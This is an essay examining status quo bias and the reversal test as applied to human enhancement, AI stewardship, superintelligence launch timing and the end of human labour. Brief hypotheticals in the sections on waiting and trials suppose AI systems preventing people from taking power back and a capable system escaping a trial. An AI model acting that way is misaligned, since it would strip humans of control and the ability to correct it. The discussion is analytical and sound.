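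Without some limit, this criticism would let everyone pass the reversal test, since anyone can report a feeling of danger. Almost every dispute about the distant future eventually comes down to intuitions about risk, and Bostrom and Ord proposed the test because such intuitions are open to bias. The feeling of danger may itself be a product of status quo bias, so it is the judgment that most needs examination.

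Her brother can still examine the feeling without claiming to know the true risk. Suppose she puts the chance that a new memory treatment would backfire at 30%. He could ask her how likely it is that giving up the treatment would backfire for people who had already taken it. If she says 30% again, and gives the same answer about any departure from any arrangement, her estimates depend on what the status quo happens to be.

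Some of that pattern would be reasonable. People who have taken a treatment for decades have evidence that it doesn't kill them, while people who are about to try it have only laboratory results, so it often makes sense to fear what is new more than what is familiar. But she should be able to say what the evidence is, and her fear should shrink as more evidence of safety arrives. The test can't show which of the two has the better estimate, but it can sometimes show that an estimate doesn't respond to evidence, which is useful even if their disagreement remains unresolved.

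### The value of waiting

A cautious person often wants to find out more about a change before deciding, rather than reject it permanently. Keeping a choice open until more is known has a value, called option value, which can make waiting sensible even when acting now would be good on average.

Suppose a change has a 60% chance of gaining 10 units and a 40% chance of losing 12. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, which is better than never acting. But suppose waiting would reveal whether to expect the gain or the loss, and would reduce the gain from 10 to 9. People would then go ahead only if they expected the gain, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 9 = 5.4.

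The advantage of waiting mostly depends on the loss being permanent. If people could undo a bad result after losing only 1.2 units, acting now would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 5.52, slightly more than waiting. Waiting also has no advantage if people learn nothing from it. If they then acted anyway, they would get 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 12 = 0.6.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never act | 0 |
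| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 0.6 |
| Act now, with no way back | 1.2 |
| Wait, learn the result, then decide | 5.4 |
| Act now, and undo a bad result for 1.2 | 5.52 |

Delay can also reduce the gain too much to be worthwhile. If it reduces the gain by *c* units, waiting is worth 0.6 × (10 − *c*), which is less than 1.2 when *c* is greater than 8.

These numbers illustrate when asymmetric caution, which means demanding stronger reasons for leaving the present state than for staying in it, makes sense. Leaving must risk a loss that people can't reverse, they must be able to learn something relevant by waiting, and what they lose by waiting must be tolerable. The learning needn't be certain. If waiting had only a probability *p* of revealing the result, and people would go ahead uninformed if it didn't, waiting would be worth 0.6 + 4.8*p*, which is better than acting now whenever *p* is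 above one in eight.

The idea goes back to environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much it is worth undeveloped. A government that preserves a valley can still build a dam there in ten years, but a government that builds the dam can't get the valley back. Arrow and Fisher showed that this gives preservation an extra value if people can expect to learn more, even for a decision-maker who isn't averse to risk at all. (Economists usually call it quasi-option value, to distinguish it from a related idea that does depend on risk aversion.)

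This reasoning favours whichever choice leaves more options open, whether or not that choice preserves the status quo. If the valley's last breeding birds were dying out, doing nothing would be irreversible, and the same argument would support intervening before anyone knew how much the birds were worth.

The argument is therefore stronger for some of the woman's three subjects than for others. A country that cut the working week by five hours could restore the hours later, though not without difficulty. Genetic changes that children inherit would be harder to reverse, and handing power to AI systems might be impossible to reverse if they could prevent people from taking it back. She could reasonably be more cautious about AI stewardship than about a slightly shorter week.

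Someone who appeals to option value is saying "not yet" rather than "no", so it's fair to ask what she hopes to learn and how. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when firms should adopt AI, notes in its discussion of earlier research that postponing a decision creates a real option only if the firm has a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose, and a genuine decision still to make. A person who would oppose enhancement whatever the evidence showed isn't keeping an option open, because she has already decided never to use it.

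### Learning by trying

People can learn some things only by trying. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* models a firm that can deploy AI at once, wait, or run a limited pilot. A firm that waits keeps its flexibility but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own offices. A pilot costs money, but it lets the firm learn something about this before deciding whether to deploy AI fully.

The same choice exists for whole societies. Suppose nobody can judge the change worth +10 or −12 without trying it, so waiting would reveal nothing, but people could try it in a tenth of the country. If it went badly, they would lose a tenth of 12, which is 1.2, and stop. If it went well, they would extend it to everyone, and the delay for the other nine-tenths would reduce the total gain from 10 to 9.1. The trial would be worth 0.6 × 9.1 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 4.98, far more than the 1.2 from acting everywhere at once.

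Small trials can help when the reversal test leaves a disagreement unresolved. If two people disagree about whether a four-day week would be good, and each suspects the other of bias, trying it in a few towns may settle more than asking them further questions. But a trial has to be small enough to contain any damage. A town can try a four-day week without affecting its neighbours, whereas a sufficiently capable AI system that escaped from a trial might affect everyone.

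Waiting can be dangerous too. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI laboratory that can pause to do safety research. A pause stops step hazard, the danger of advancing to new capabilities, but not state hazard, the danger from systems that already exist. An extra month of research is worth taking when it reduces later danger by more than the danger added by pausing for that month.

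Suppose the remaining development carries a 20% chance of disaster, and pausing for a month of research would reduce that to 19.6%. If existing systems create a 0.1% chance of disaster each month, the pause lowers the total risk, but if they create a 0.5% chance, it raises the total slightly. This comparison assumes that the laboratory later resumes development just as it would have without the pause. The assumption fails if computing power keeps growing during the pause, because the laboratory might then move faster once it started again.

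### Surgery or roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026), one of the test's inventors, considers when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His argument centres on the harm of delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, while critics have compared it to playing Russian roulette. He prefers the surgery comparison because waiting isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine improves enormously.

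He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. When *x* is the probability of disaster, launching increases life expectancy if

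(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The general version is *x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual risks of death, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life, before and after a successful launch. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise only from 97% to about 99%. Length of life matters far more. If superintelligence gave people 60 years of the same quality instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33%. The 97% figure therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would defeat ageing.

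The formula also treats a life of 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as valuable as one of 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. He therefore also uses models in which each additional year adds less value than the one before. If we adjust the simple formula for the degree of risk aversion he takes from health economics, the limit falls to about 93%, which is still high.

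Launching now or never is a crude choice, because safety research might make a later launch less dangerous. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of disaster falls by a fixed percentage each year. People should wait as long as the fall in that risk is worth more than the chance of dying before the launch. His solution implies that they should launch as soon as the risk drops to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* is the rate at which it is falling. The table shows what this gives with 40 years of life left before the launch and 1,400 after it:

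| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The wait before launching AGI is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. When research achieves almost nothing, people gain little by waiting, and when it succeeds quickly, they don't have to wait long. If research reduced the danger by only 1% a year, people who cared only about their own life expectancy should launch even at a 50% risk of extinction.

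People of different ages should also want different launch dates. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the same formula implies that someone with 10 years left should accept a 48% risk, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor would generally benefit from an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He adds that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date.

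His more elaborate models come closer to the reasoning about option value. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it in their work. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

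He also considers tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. A system with a 95% chance of causing disaster would pass a single test only 5% of the time, while one with a 20% chance would pass 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance 90% of the time. Such tests are quite good at identifying terrible systems but do little to separate worrying ones from fairly safe ones. Once these tests exist, the best plan is a rule for which results would justify a launch, rather than a fixed date. The tests are useless if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

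### Who takes the risk, and who agreed to it

Bostrom restricts the analysis to people who are already alive and says he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this hard to forgive, partly because Bostrom's earlier writings did so much to persuade people that the distant future matters. He accuses Bostrom of publishing an argument that encourages haste while remaining able to deny that he recommended it. Bostrom does state that the analysis doesn't imply support for any particular policy, but a reader who remembers only the surgery comparison and the 97% figure will come away thinking that it supports haste.

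The omission makes a large difference to the numbers. Suppose every living person valued the survival of humanity as much as *F* extra years of their own life, and suppose humanity would certainly survive without superintelligence. Launching would then be better only if *x* were below 1,360/(1,400 + *F*). With *F* at zero, this gives the original 97%. The limit would fall to 49% if *F* were about 1,400 years, and to 10% if it were about 12,200. People would have to care a good deal about posterity for the answer to change, but they wouldn't have to be wholly devoted to it.

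Häggström also objects that Bostrom mostly counts well-being and ignores what people want. He expects that the average person, if asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, would think the question was mad. He may well be right, but status quo bias could explain part of that reaction. If people already lived for 1,400 years and could escape a single 1% danger of extinction only by going back to ordinary lifespans, presumably few would agree to go back, although they would be choosing between the same two prospects. Many more would give up the extra centuries if the danger were 95%, so refusing the longer life at that risk is easy to understand from either starting point.

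Häggström's strongest objection is that a heart patient consents to his own operation, while a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. He thinks it would be reasonable to require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and he complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent at all. Showing that people's preferences are biased wouldn't answer this objection, because a surgeon who suspects a patient is irrationally attached to his present condition still needs permission to operate.

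Another objection concerns how the deaths would be distributed. In footnote 21, Bostrom says that the probability of extinction could more generally stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The go/no-go formula then gives the same result for a launch with a 95% chance of killing everyone and a launch that is certain to kill 95% of people, chosen at random. If survivors live 1,400 years each, average life expectancy is 70 years in both cases, compared with 40 without a launch. Hardly anyone would approve of the second launch, yet it is arguably less terrible than the first, because the survivors could have children and humanity would continue.

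A defender could point to two real differences between the cases. Deliberately killing most of humanity is a monstrous wrong in a way that allowing a dangerous technology to go ahead may not be. Random killing also leaves people with very unequal fates, while in the other case everyone lives or dies together. But a company that launched a system it thought had a 95% chance of killing everyone could hardly claim that it was merely allowing technology to progress. The comparison shows that an increase in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch.

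The formula also treats death as the worst possible outcome. If a failed launch might leave people alive under a cruel and permanent tyranny, the value of that outcome could be far below zero, and the acceptable risk would be lower. But people who would otherwise die soon have an urgent interest in speed, which most discussions of AI risk overlook. In his comparison with surgery, Bostrom is right at least that waiting is also risky and that some of the losses it causes are irreversible.

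### A pause is also an attempt

Because AI development continues by default, slowing it down is an intervention, and it can backfire like any other. Bostrom lists many ways this might happen. A pause that came too early might make people less willing to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes that outsiders cannot inspect. If chips and algorithms kept improving while companies held back from building new systems, the end of the pause might bring a sudden leap more dangerous than steady progress.

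These are possibilities, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are. Someone who cites them against a pause must show that attempting one would probably make matters worse on the whole, just as an opponent of enhancement who fears that it would backfire must show this about enhancement. A long list of things that could go wrong isn't enough, since anyone could write one about continuing at full speed.

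The risk of a pause depends heavily on how it is brought about. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new enforcement authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks the leader is only a few months ahead, so the pause would be short. An international ban could last much longer and prevent rivals from taking over the work, but it might become permanent, which would destroy the option value that was supposed to justify waiting.

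Bostrom illustrates the danger of endless postponement with a swimmer who has decided to go in but can't face the cold water. Each time she thinks "not today", and she can repeat this indefinitely without ever deciding not to swim. A government could delay superintelligence in the same way, concluding each year that one more year of research would be wise. It could partly guard against this by writing down beforehand which test results would be good enough to go ahead and which would be bad enough to stop.

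## Reasons to keep valuable things that already exist

Suppose a change had no transition costs and was certain to succeed. The woman could still object that it would destroy something valuable, and that whatever took its place would be a different thing, however good. G. A. Cohen (2011) defends this kind of objection in *Rescuing conservatism*, arguing for "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. If Cohen is right, she has a reason to prefer the present that doesn't depend on transition costs or risk.

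### Valuing a thing and valuing what it carries

Cohen thinks we should value a painting as the particular thing it is, not only for the beauty it contains. If only its beauty mattered, we should be happy to burn it in exchange for a slightly more beautiful one.

*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates Cohen's view with a story about Michelangelo. After carving his David from a uniquely rare material, he realises that he could have used it to make an even better sculpture of Eve. Everyone agrees that Eve would be better and that he would succeed in making it, but he would have to destroy David to get the material. On Cohen's view, he should leave David alone.

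David has what Cohen calls particular value. It is valuable in itself, so even people with no connection to it have a reason to preserve it. Other things have personal value, which comes from their relation to someone. A bride may keep her wedding dress although she could buy a finer one, and nobody else need care about it. (Cohen also thinks we should accept some things as given, an idea close to Sandel's openness to the unbidden.)

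The difference between personal and particular value matters for lasting changes, because personal value can disappear along with the people who hold it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason to preserve things on the pain of losing what we have become attached to. This reason resembles a transition cost, since people born after the change would never have been attached to what was lost. If a thing has particular value, its loss is regrettable even when nobody remembers it.

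Pugh and colleagues suspect that a thing's history matters more than its mere existence. Suppose Michelangelo had enough material to make Eve without touching David, and then at once wanted to break Eve up to make something better still. We would mind this much less than losing David, because people haven't admired Eve for centuries. If history does matter in this way, old institutions have a stronger claim to protection than recent ones. But people also tend to overrate things for being old, so bias is most likely in the same cases where Cohen's principle seems most persuasive.

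### Nebel's defence of status quo bias

Nebel uses Cohen's principle to argue that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. Calling a preference biased, in his sense, only describes what motivates the person and leaves open whether she also has a good reason for it. Some good reasons to prefer a thing exist only while the thing does, so a preference could change with the status quo and still be justified.

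Nebel next considers the view that all our reasons come from our desires. Defenders of this view often count only desires that would survive full information and clear thinking. But people show status quo bias even when they know as much about the alternatives as about the current option, so more information wouldn't always remove it. Defenders could stipulate that an ideally rational person ignores which option is current, but that would assume the bias is irrational without explaining why.

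Theorists who find reasons only in desires might call the bias arbitrary. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, so he would rather have hours of agony next Tuesday than five minutes of slight pain on any other day. The obvious explanation of his mistake is that agony is just as bad on a Tuesday, but these theorists can't appeal to the badness of agony. They could say that "on a Tuesday" is an artificial category. But "now" is no more artificial than "me", and it seems perfectly rational to care especially about yourself.

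Nebel concludes that such theories can't condemn status quo bias. This doesn't help the woman much, because she judged that enhancement would be bad for the world, and that judgment can be mistaken whatever she desires.

She gets more help from theories on which we have reason to prefer some things whatever we want. If Cohen's principle is true, the existence of a valuable thing can give us such a reason. Nebel illustrates it with the biblical story of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's wealth and kill his children, and later gives him ten children and twice as many animals as before. The animals may be ample compensation, but Job still has reason to wish his first children had lived. Nebel also cites a poem in which W. B. Yeats distinguishes loving a woman for herself alone from loving her for her yellow hair. If you love someone, replacing her with a person who has better qualities wouldn't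 make you better off in love.

Nearly any moral theory can explain why Job shouldn't be content, since his children were people with lives of their own. Nebel uses the examples as analogies to show what it is like to value something as irreplaceable. The analogy works fairly well for a great sculpture, but it is rather weak when applied to a forty-hour week.

### How both directions can be worse

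Using Cohen's principle, the woman could say that either raising or lowering intelligence would destroy valuable ways of life that exist now. This gives her the reason that the reversal test requires for keeping intelligence at its present level.

Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, states the principle as a formula. We should replace something worth *x* with something worth *y* only if *y* − *x* is greater than Δ(*x*), the extra weight the first thing gets because it already exists. Suppose our present way of life is worth 10 and gets an extra 3. If higher intelligence would replace it with a way of life worth 12, the change counts as 12 − 13 = −1. If lower intelligence would replace it with one worth 7, the change counts as 7 − 13 = −6. By this formula, someone is right to reject both changes, although the first would be an improvement of 2 without the extra weight.

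The same reasoning could justify some loss aversion. The person in the earlier example counted losses double, so she kept whichever arrangement she already had. On Cohen's principle, losing a valuable thing is worse than failing to gain an equally valuable one, so she may be right to give some losses extra weight. But the principle doesn't justify counting every loss double, because many things we lose, such as a sum of money, have no value as particular things.

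Nebel calls this a "partial" rescue because other reasons can outweigh the reason to preserve. If higher intelligence would bring a way of life worth 14, it would be right to go ahead, though people could still regret what they lost. Nobody knows how large the extra weight should be. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, Harry (2007) quotes Cohen declining to say how far his principle should guide practice when it conflicts with other truths. Without some estimate, the woman can't tell whether her reason is strong enough to justify her conclusion.

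### A reason or a restatement

Cohen knew about the reversal test and denied that it applied to his view. According to Nebel, he pointed to the paragraph in which Bostrom and Ord limit their argument to judgments about consequences. Cohen was instead arguing that we shouldn't treat a valuable thing merely as a means to producing more value. He could therefore admit that replacing such a thing would increase total value and still oppose replacing it.

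This defence works only for someone who doesn't claim that enhancement would make things worse. The woman said it would be bad, which is a judgment about consequences. Nebel also argues that a principle about what we should do can affect how good an outcome is. Suppose you could save two drowning strangers by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. Although two deaths are normally worse than one, Nebel finds it plausible that the world is better overall if you leave your mother the lifebuoy, partly because you act rightly. Similarly, a world might be better partly because people in it preserve what they have reason to preserve.

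Like Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, Nebel suspects that Cohen's principle expresses status quo bias, but he thinks the bias can be rational. A critic will answer that we believe the principle only because cases like David's seem convincing, and that a bias towards what exists would make them seem convincing even if the principle were false.

Nebel's way of recognising the bias can't settle this, because both a biased person and a follower of Cohen would change their preferences if the status quo changed. But a follower of Cohen should be able to name the valuable thing that a change would destroy, and she should stop favouring the status quo when there is no such thing. She should also care about valuable things in other people's societies, even when she would never have chosen them for her own. If the woman fails these checks, she is using the principle as an excuse. If she passes, her view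 is at least consistent, although the principle behind it might still be false.

Some philosophers have looked for a reason to conserve valuable things that doesn't depend on the mere fact that they exist. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) proposes that certain features of things directly make them worth conserving, and claims to avoid status quo bias rather than justify it. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that Cohen's own cases don't support his principle over ordinary theories of value, but that a different case does support it for people who share his attitude.

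Bader sees another problem with treating existence as extra value, because the replacement will get the extra value too. Suppose people with a way of life worth 10 can move to one worth 12 or one worth 14, and whichever they have counts for 3 more. They should choose the one worth 14. If they carelessly choose the one worth 12, it then counts as 15, so they should stay there even though the one worth 14 is still available. Bader thinks it more promising to say that valuable things have a status we must respect. That may well be right, but the woman's objection would then be about how we may treat things, which the reversal test doesn't examine.

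The principle also covers future things that will exist whatever we choose, because, as Bader explains, Cohen counts them among the things that exist. If a world transformed by AI were certain to arrive, the principle would favour the valuable things in that world as much as those it replaced. The woman can therefore appeal to the principle only if people can still choose whether that world arrives.

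### How much a change must destroy

Cohen's principle would forbid nearly every change if any alteration to a valuable thing counted as destroying it, so he distinguishes a thing's identity from its exact condition. All Souls, his Oxford college, installed plumbing and electricity and remained the same college. Pugh and colleagues suggest that it would lose some of its identity if someone turned the chapel into a gym or built a beautiful glass tower in the main quad.

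They call a change "organic" if it respects existing value by keeping enough continuity with a thing's history. Speed by itself doesn't determine whether a change is organic. Building the glass tower slowly wouldn't make it fit in, while electricians could wire the college in a week without harming it. They admit that the idea is hard to define and has many borderline cases. People can disagree even about simple cases. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016) discusses Cohen's example of a professor at a college for undergraduates who opposes admitting doctoral students. Doctoral students would improve the teaching, but he thinks that catering only to undergraduates is part of what the college is.

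This limit weakens the principle in exactly the cases where the woman needs it. A double rejection is most suspicious when the changes are small, and small changes seldom destroy anything. Pugh and colleagues point out that average IQ scores have risen for several generations, and few people would say that human nature lost something precious as a result. Cohen's principle can help her reject minds utterly unlike ours, an opinion the reversal test did little to challenge anyway, but it gives her almost no reason to reject a slightly better memory.

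She might reply that small changes add up. Cohen imagines a man who keeps replacing defective parts of his body, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial ones, and Cohen finds this ghastly. Perhaps no single replacement destroys the man, but enough of them might. This is a good reason to watch where a series of changes is heading, but it doesn't show that the series should stop at the first step.

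Some changes preserve what is valuable. Pugh and colleagues argue that a drug that stopped ageing would conserve memories and abilities that a person would otherwise lose. Cohen wouldn't want to eliminate envy from humanity, because he thinks our faults are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish. Pugh and colleagues respond with the example of Charles, who takes a drug to reduce the envy that is ruining his marriage. He gives up a feature of himself to save something he values far more. Parents can love a child as she is and still try to improve her, which is different from wanting another child instead.

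### What is unjust or painful

Much of what exists is bad, and Nebel says that Cohen's principle gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm. He warns that people may use the principle to rationalise keeping them. The difficult cases mix good and bad, like ancient Egypt, which had both slavery and the pyramids. He believes that ending an injustice usually matters more than preserving the good things that depend on it, even if we have reason to regret their loss.

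According to Pugh and colleagues, Cohen held that justice always overrides the conservative bias. He also thought that people shouldn't be worse off through bad luck alone. Pugh and colleagues point out that these two views together seem to support enhancing people whose genes gave them less talent than others, even though Cohen's conservative principle appears to oppose enhancement.

Bader asks why existence should strengthen the case for keeping good things without strengthening the case for getting rid of bad ones. If it did both, people could justify an endless series of changes for the worse. Suppose a bad arrangement is worth −10 but counts as −13 because it exists. Replacing it with one worth −12 then looks like an improvement. Once the new arrangement exists, it counts as −15, so replacing it with one worth −14 looks like an improvement too. The obvious solution is to apply the bias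 only to good things. That seems reasonable, since we cherish good things as particular things but want bad ones gone only because they are bad. However, Cohen doesn't explain why the bias should be limited in this way.

Someone using this principle to defend paid work would therefore have to separate the good parts of the work from the bad. The principle might protect a fishing crew's skills and comradeship, but not the cold, the injuries or the fear of losing the boat. The defender would also need to show that the good parts couldn't survive without the bad ones.

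### Preferences that follow the status quo

A follower of Cohen prefers whichever of two things already exists. Nebel notes that Tversky and Kahneman describe such people as having different preferences from different starting points. These preferences don't contradict each other, because nobody holds both at once.

But some preferences that change with circumstances are plainly unhealthy. In the fable, a fox who can't reach the grapes decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen described dominated wives and hopeless beggars who learn to want only what they can get. These are adaptive preferences, shaped by the options people have had. If such a wife comes to prefer her domination, we shouldn't conclude that it is good for her.

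The philosopher Dale Dorsey attributes such cases to status quo bias. His main example is Erin, who spends years trying to become a great dancer, fails, and becomes a painter. To avoid a life of frustration, she trains herself to prefer painting. Dorsey thinks her new preference doesn't make a great painter's life better for her than a great dancer's, because how good a life is for someone can't depend on how likely they are to live it.

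Nebel replies that this principle rules out too much. For example, staying with feet and inches may be best for the United States partly because Americans already use them. He thinks we can condemn the wife's preference more directly, since she has strong reasons not to want to be dominated, however used to it she is. Erin has no such reasons not to want to paint. She has some reason to remain a painter, because she now thinks of herself as one, but that reason may be weak if she learns that she could succeed as a dancer.

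He also distinguishes the benefits of having a preference from the value of the thing preferred. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum says that a short child who wants to be the world's best basketball player would do well to give up the dream. The child may be happier for it, but that doesn't make other lives better than a basketball star's. Likewise, learning to like idleness might be a sensible way to cope with a world without jobs, but it wouldn't show that idleness was good.

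If the people living in a post-AGI world would endorse it, that would be weak evidence that we have a reason to want it now, because most people become attached to the lives they have. People in that world would be glad of their particular friends and children, who might never have existed without AGI, just as people in a world that never built AGI would be glad of theirs. Bader's objection to Cohen has the same structure. A way of life worth 12 should seem a poor exchange for ours while ours exists and counts as 13. Once the new way of life exists, it counts as 15, and its inhabitants should be glad of the exchange.

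Suppose we think a post-AGI world is equally likely to be better or worse than ours, and that its inhabitants would endorse it 95% of the time if it were better and 80% of the time if it were worse. Learning that they would endorse it raises the chance that it is better from 50% to only 54%, while learning that they would reject it lowers the chance to 20%. On these invented numbers, we would learn much more from their rejection than from their approval.

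They might also approve because what they can appreciate has changed. Davies (2016), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, discusses Nicholas Agar's argument that radical enhancement would alienate us from what we now value, and that we should avoid it even if it gave us something better. Davies doubts that the alienation would be as severe as Agar predicts. If Davies is right, enhanced people could still appreciate our way of life, and their opinion of it would be better informed than Agar's argument suggests.

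Our present preferences have also adapted to our circumstances. People who have always needed wages may overrate work for the same reason that people without jobs might overrate leisure, so we can't assume that our own opinion is the unbiased one. Either opinion deserves more trust if the person can say what is good about her way of life, knows what the alternative is like, and would be free to leave. But Nebel thinks that our present attitudes may also legitimately affect what is good for us. He would have to care much less about philosophy to prefer life as a great basketball player, and he sees no reason to judge his life from the viewpoint of someone so unlike him.

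### A craft, a language and self-government

Suppose machines could make better violins than any human, for a tenth of the price. Cohen would plausibly want to preserve violin-making by hand, since it is an old and valuable practice that many people love. But the machines would destroy the practice only if everyone gave it up. If 5,000 people make violins now and 500 would be enough to pass on the skills, Cohen's principle gives us a reason to keep at least 500. It doesn't imply that 5,000 is the right number, so it can't justify the view that both more and fewer violin-makers would be bad.

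A language changes all the time without ceasing to be itself, so the principle allows new words for new machines. But it does give us a reason to regret the death of a language, even if its last speakers' grandchildren can talk to far more people in another one. Good machine translation might make it pointless to learn a small language, or it might let speakers find work without abandoning theirs. The principle would favour whichever use of AI kept the language alive, but it would be unjust for parents or governments to keep children from learning a language they needed just to preserve an old one.

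Human self-government is the most important of these examples. If AI systems made most of the important collective decisions, people might lose the practice of arguing with one another, choosing their rulers and living with the results. A follower of Cohen could regret this even if the systems governed somewhat better than people do. She could also accept a good deal of help from AI, because officials who use software to forecast tax revenue are still governing.

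However, the principle gives the woman a reason to oppose only one of the two changes. Letting AI make most decisions might destroy self-government, but removing every automated decision from public life would destroy little that anyone cherishes. She needs another reason to oppose removing them, such as the convenience of automatic traffic lights.

She might add that we should prefer human government because humans are our own group. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* considers how this loyalty differs from racism or sexism. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has suggested that partiality to a group is reasonable when its members share a history that has produced something good, as citizens do if they have built a health service together. A former SS soldier has no such reason to favour his old comrades. On this view, people in a long-established democracy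 would have a reason to be loyal to their institutions, though a weaker one than their reason to be loyal to their friends.

People living under a dictatorship have little self-government to preserve, so Cohen's principle would give them little reason to reject rule by a benevolent AI. But we would probably still think they should have the chance to govern themselves. If so, the best argument for self-government is that people are entitled to it, whether or not they already have it.

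## Applying the test to the end of human labour

The woman thinks it would be bad if AI eliminated all jobs and bad if people had to do more drudgery. To tell whether she has rejected change in both directions, we need to know which quantity she has in mind. Full automation would lower at least four: the hours people work each week, the share of adults in paid work, the need to work in order to live, and the economic value of human labour, which is what anyone would pay for an hour of it. Raising each one would be a different change, and she could be biased about one quantity and sensible about another.

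### The man who wants 25 hours

Most opponents of full automation would presumably reject a longer working week. If they also reject a slightly shorter one, they need a reason for keeping the present length.

Losing pay would be a reason to oppose shorter hours. Someone who could choose their own hours at a fixed hourly wage would stop when another hour was no longer worth the money. They would then dislike a change in either direction, like the man who set his thermostat to a comfortable temperature. But few people choose their hours so freely, and in an automated economy machines would produce whatever a person stopped producing. It's fairer to ask whether people would want fewer hours for the same weekly pay. Anyone who refused would need a reason other than pay for working the extra hours.

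Suppose a man works 40 hours a week, thinks 25 would be ideal, and dislikes any other week in proportion to its distance from 25. His present week is 15 hours away from the ideal, a life without work is 25 hours away, and an 80-hour week is 55 hours away. He therefore prefers his present week to both alternatives. Someone who offered him only those alternatives might conclude that he was attached to 40 hours and accuse him of status quo bias.

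The accusation would be false, because he hasn't rejected change in both directions. He would gladly move to 35 hours, or to any shorter week of more than 10. As with intelligence, rejecting two very large changes shows little about how someone would judge small ones. He objects to losing the last ten hours, and nothing in his answers suggests that this objection is related to the status quo.

### Why people stop working

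The opposite of a fall in the share of adults in work is a rise. An opponent of full automation who regrets unemployment would welcome a rise, at least until everyone who wanted a job had one, so she passes the test. Someone who thinks the present share is about right would also need to explain why a change in either direction would be worse.

However, the share is a poor guide to whether people are better off, because it doesn't show who has stopped working or why. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales et al., 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, compares several groups who already live without jobs. Unemployment harms people's mental health and their satisfaction with life, and lost income explains only part of the harm. Yet over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. The 20–30% of retirees who feel that they had no choice about retiring fare more like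 the unemployed. In one study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, worse even than those who worked mainly for the money and would rather have been at home.

A person who rejects both a rise and a fall in employment may be picturing pensioners forced back to work in the first case and workers laid off in the second. She would then be objecting to compulsion both times, which is a good reason to reject both changes.

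### The need to work in order to live

The reversal test is most useful when applied to the need to work. The opposite of removing that need would be to make people more dependent on wages, for example by cutting unemployment benefit or raising the pension age. Many opponents of full automation would call that cruel. If they also reject slightly higher benefits or a slightly earlier pension, they are claiming that the present degree of compulsion to work is about right.

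The usual defence of requiring people to work is that somebody has to do the work. That is a good reason today, but it gets weaker as machines take over. Someone who relies on it should want people to face less pressure to work as automation advances. If she would keep the pressure the same even when machines could produce everything, she must have another reason, such as a belief that people would waste their freedom, or she may simply be used to the present arrangement.

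Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, tried to measure how much people would want in exchange for their jobs. Working with the polling organisation More in Common, he surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. He asked the 7,106 who were in work whether they would quit for a guaranteed income, beginning at 60% of their salary and rising in steps to 120%. A slight majority would quit for 80% and about three-quarters for 100%, but 20% refused even 120%. (The Indian figures come from an online sample with far more graduates than the country as a whole.)

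A person who refuses 100% of her salary to leave her job is in effect offering to work for nothing, since she would have the same money either way. One who refuses 120% is giving up a fifth of her salary to keep working. Some of those who refused may have expected a promotion, but Jacobs doubts that this explains much, because the youngest workers, who have the most promotions ahead of them, asked for the least on average. Status quo bias might explain a little, since everyone already had the job, but it clearly doesn't strongly affect the three-quarters who would leave for the same pay.

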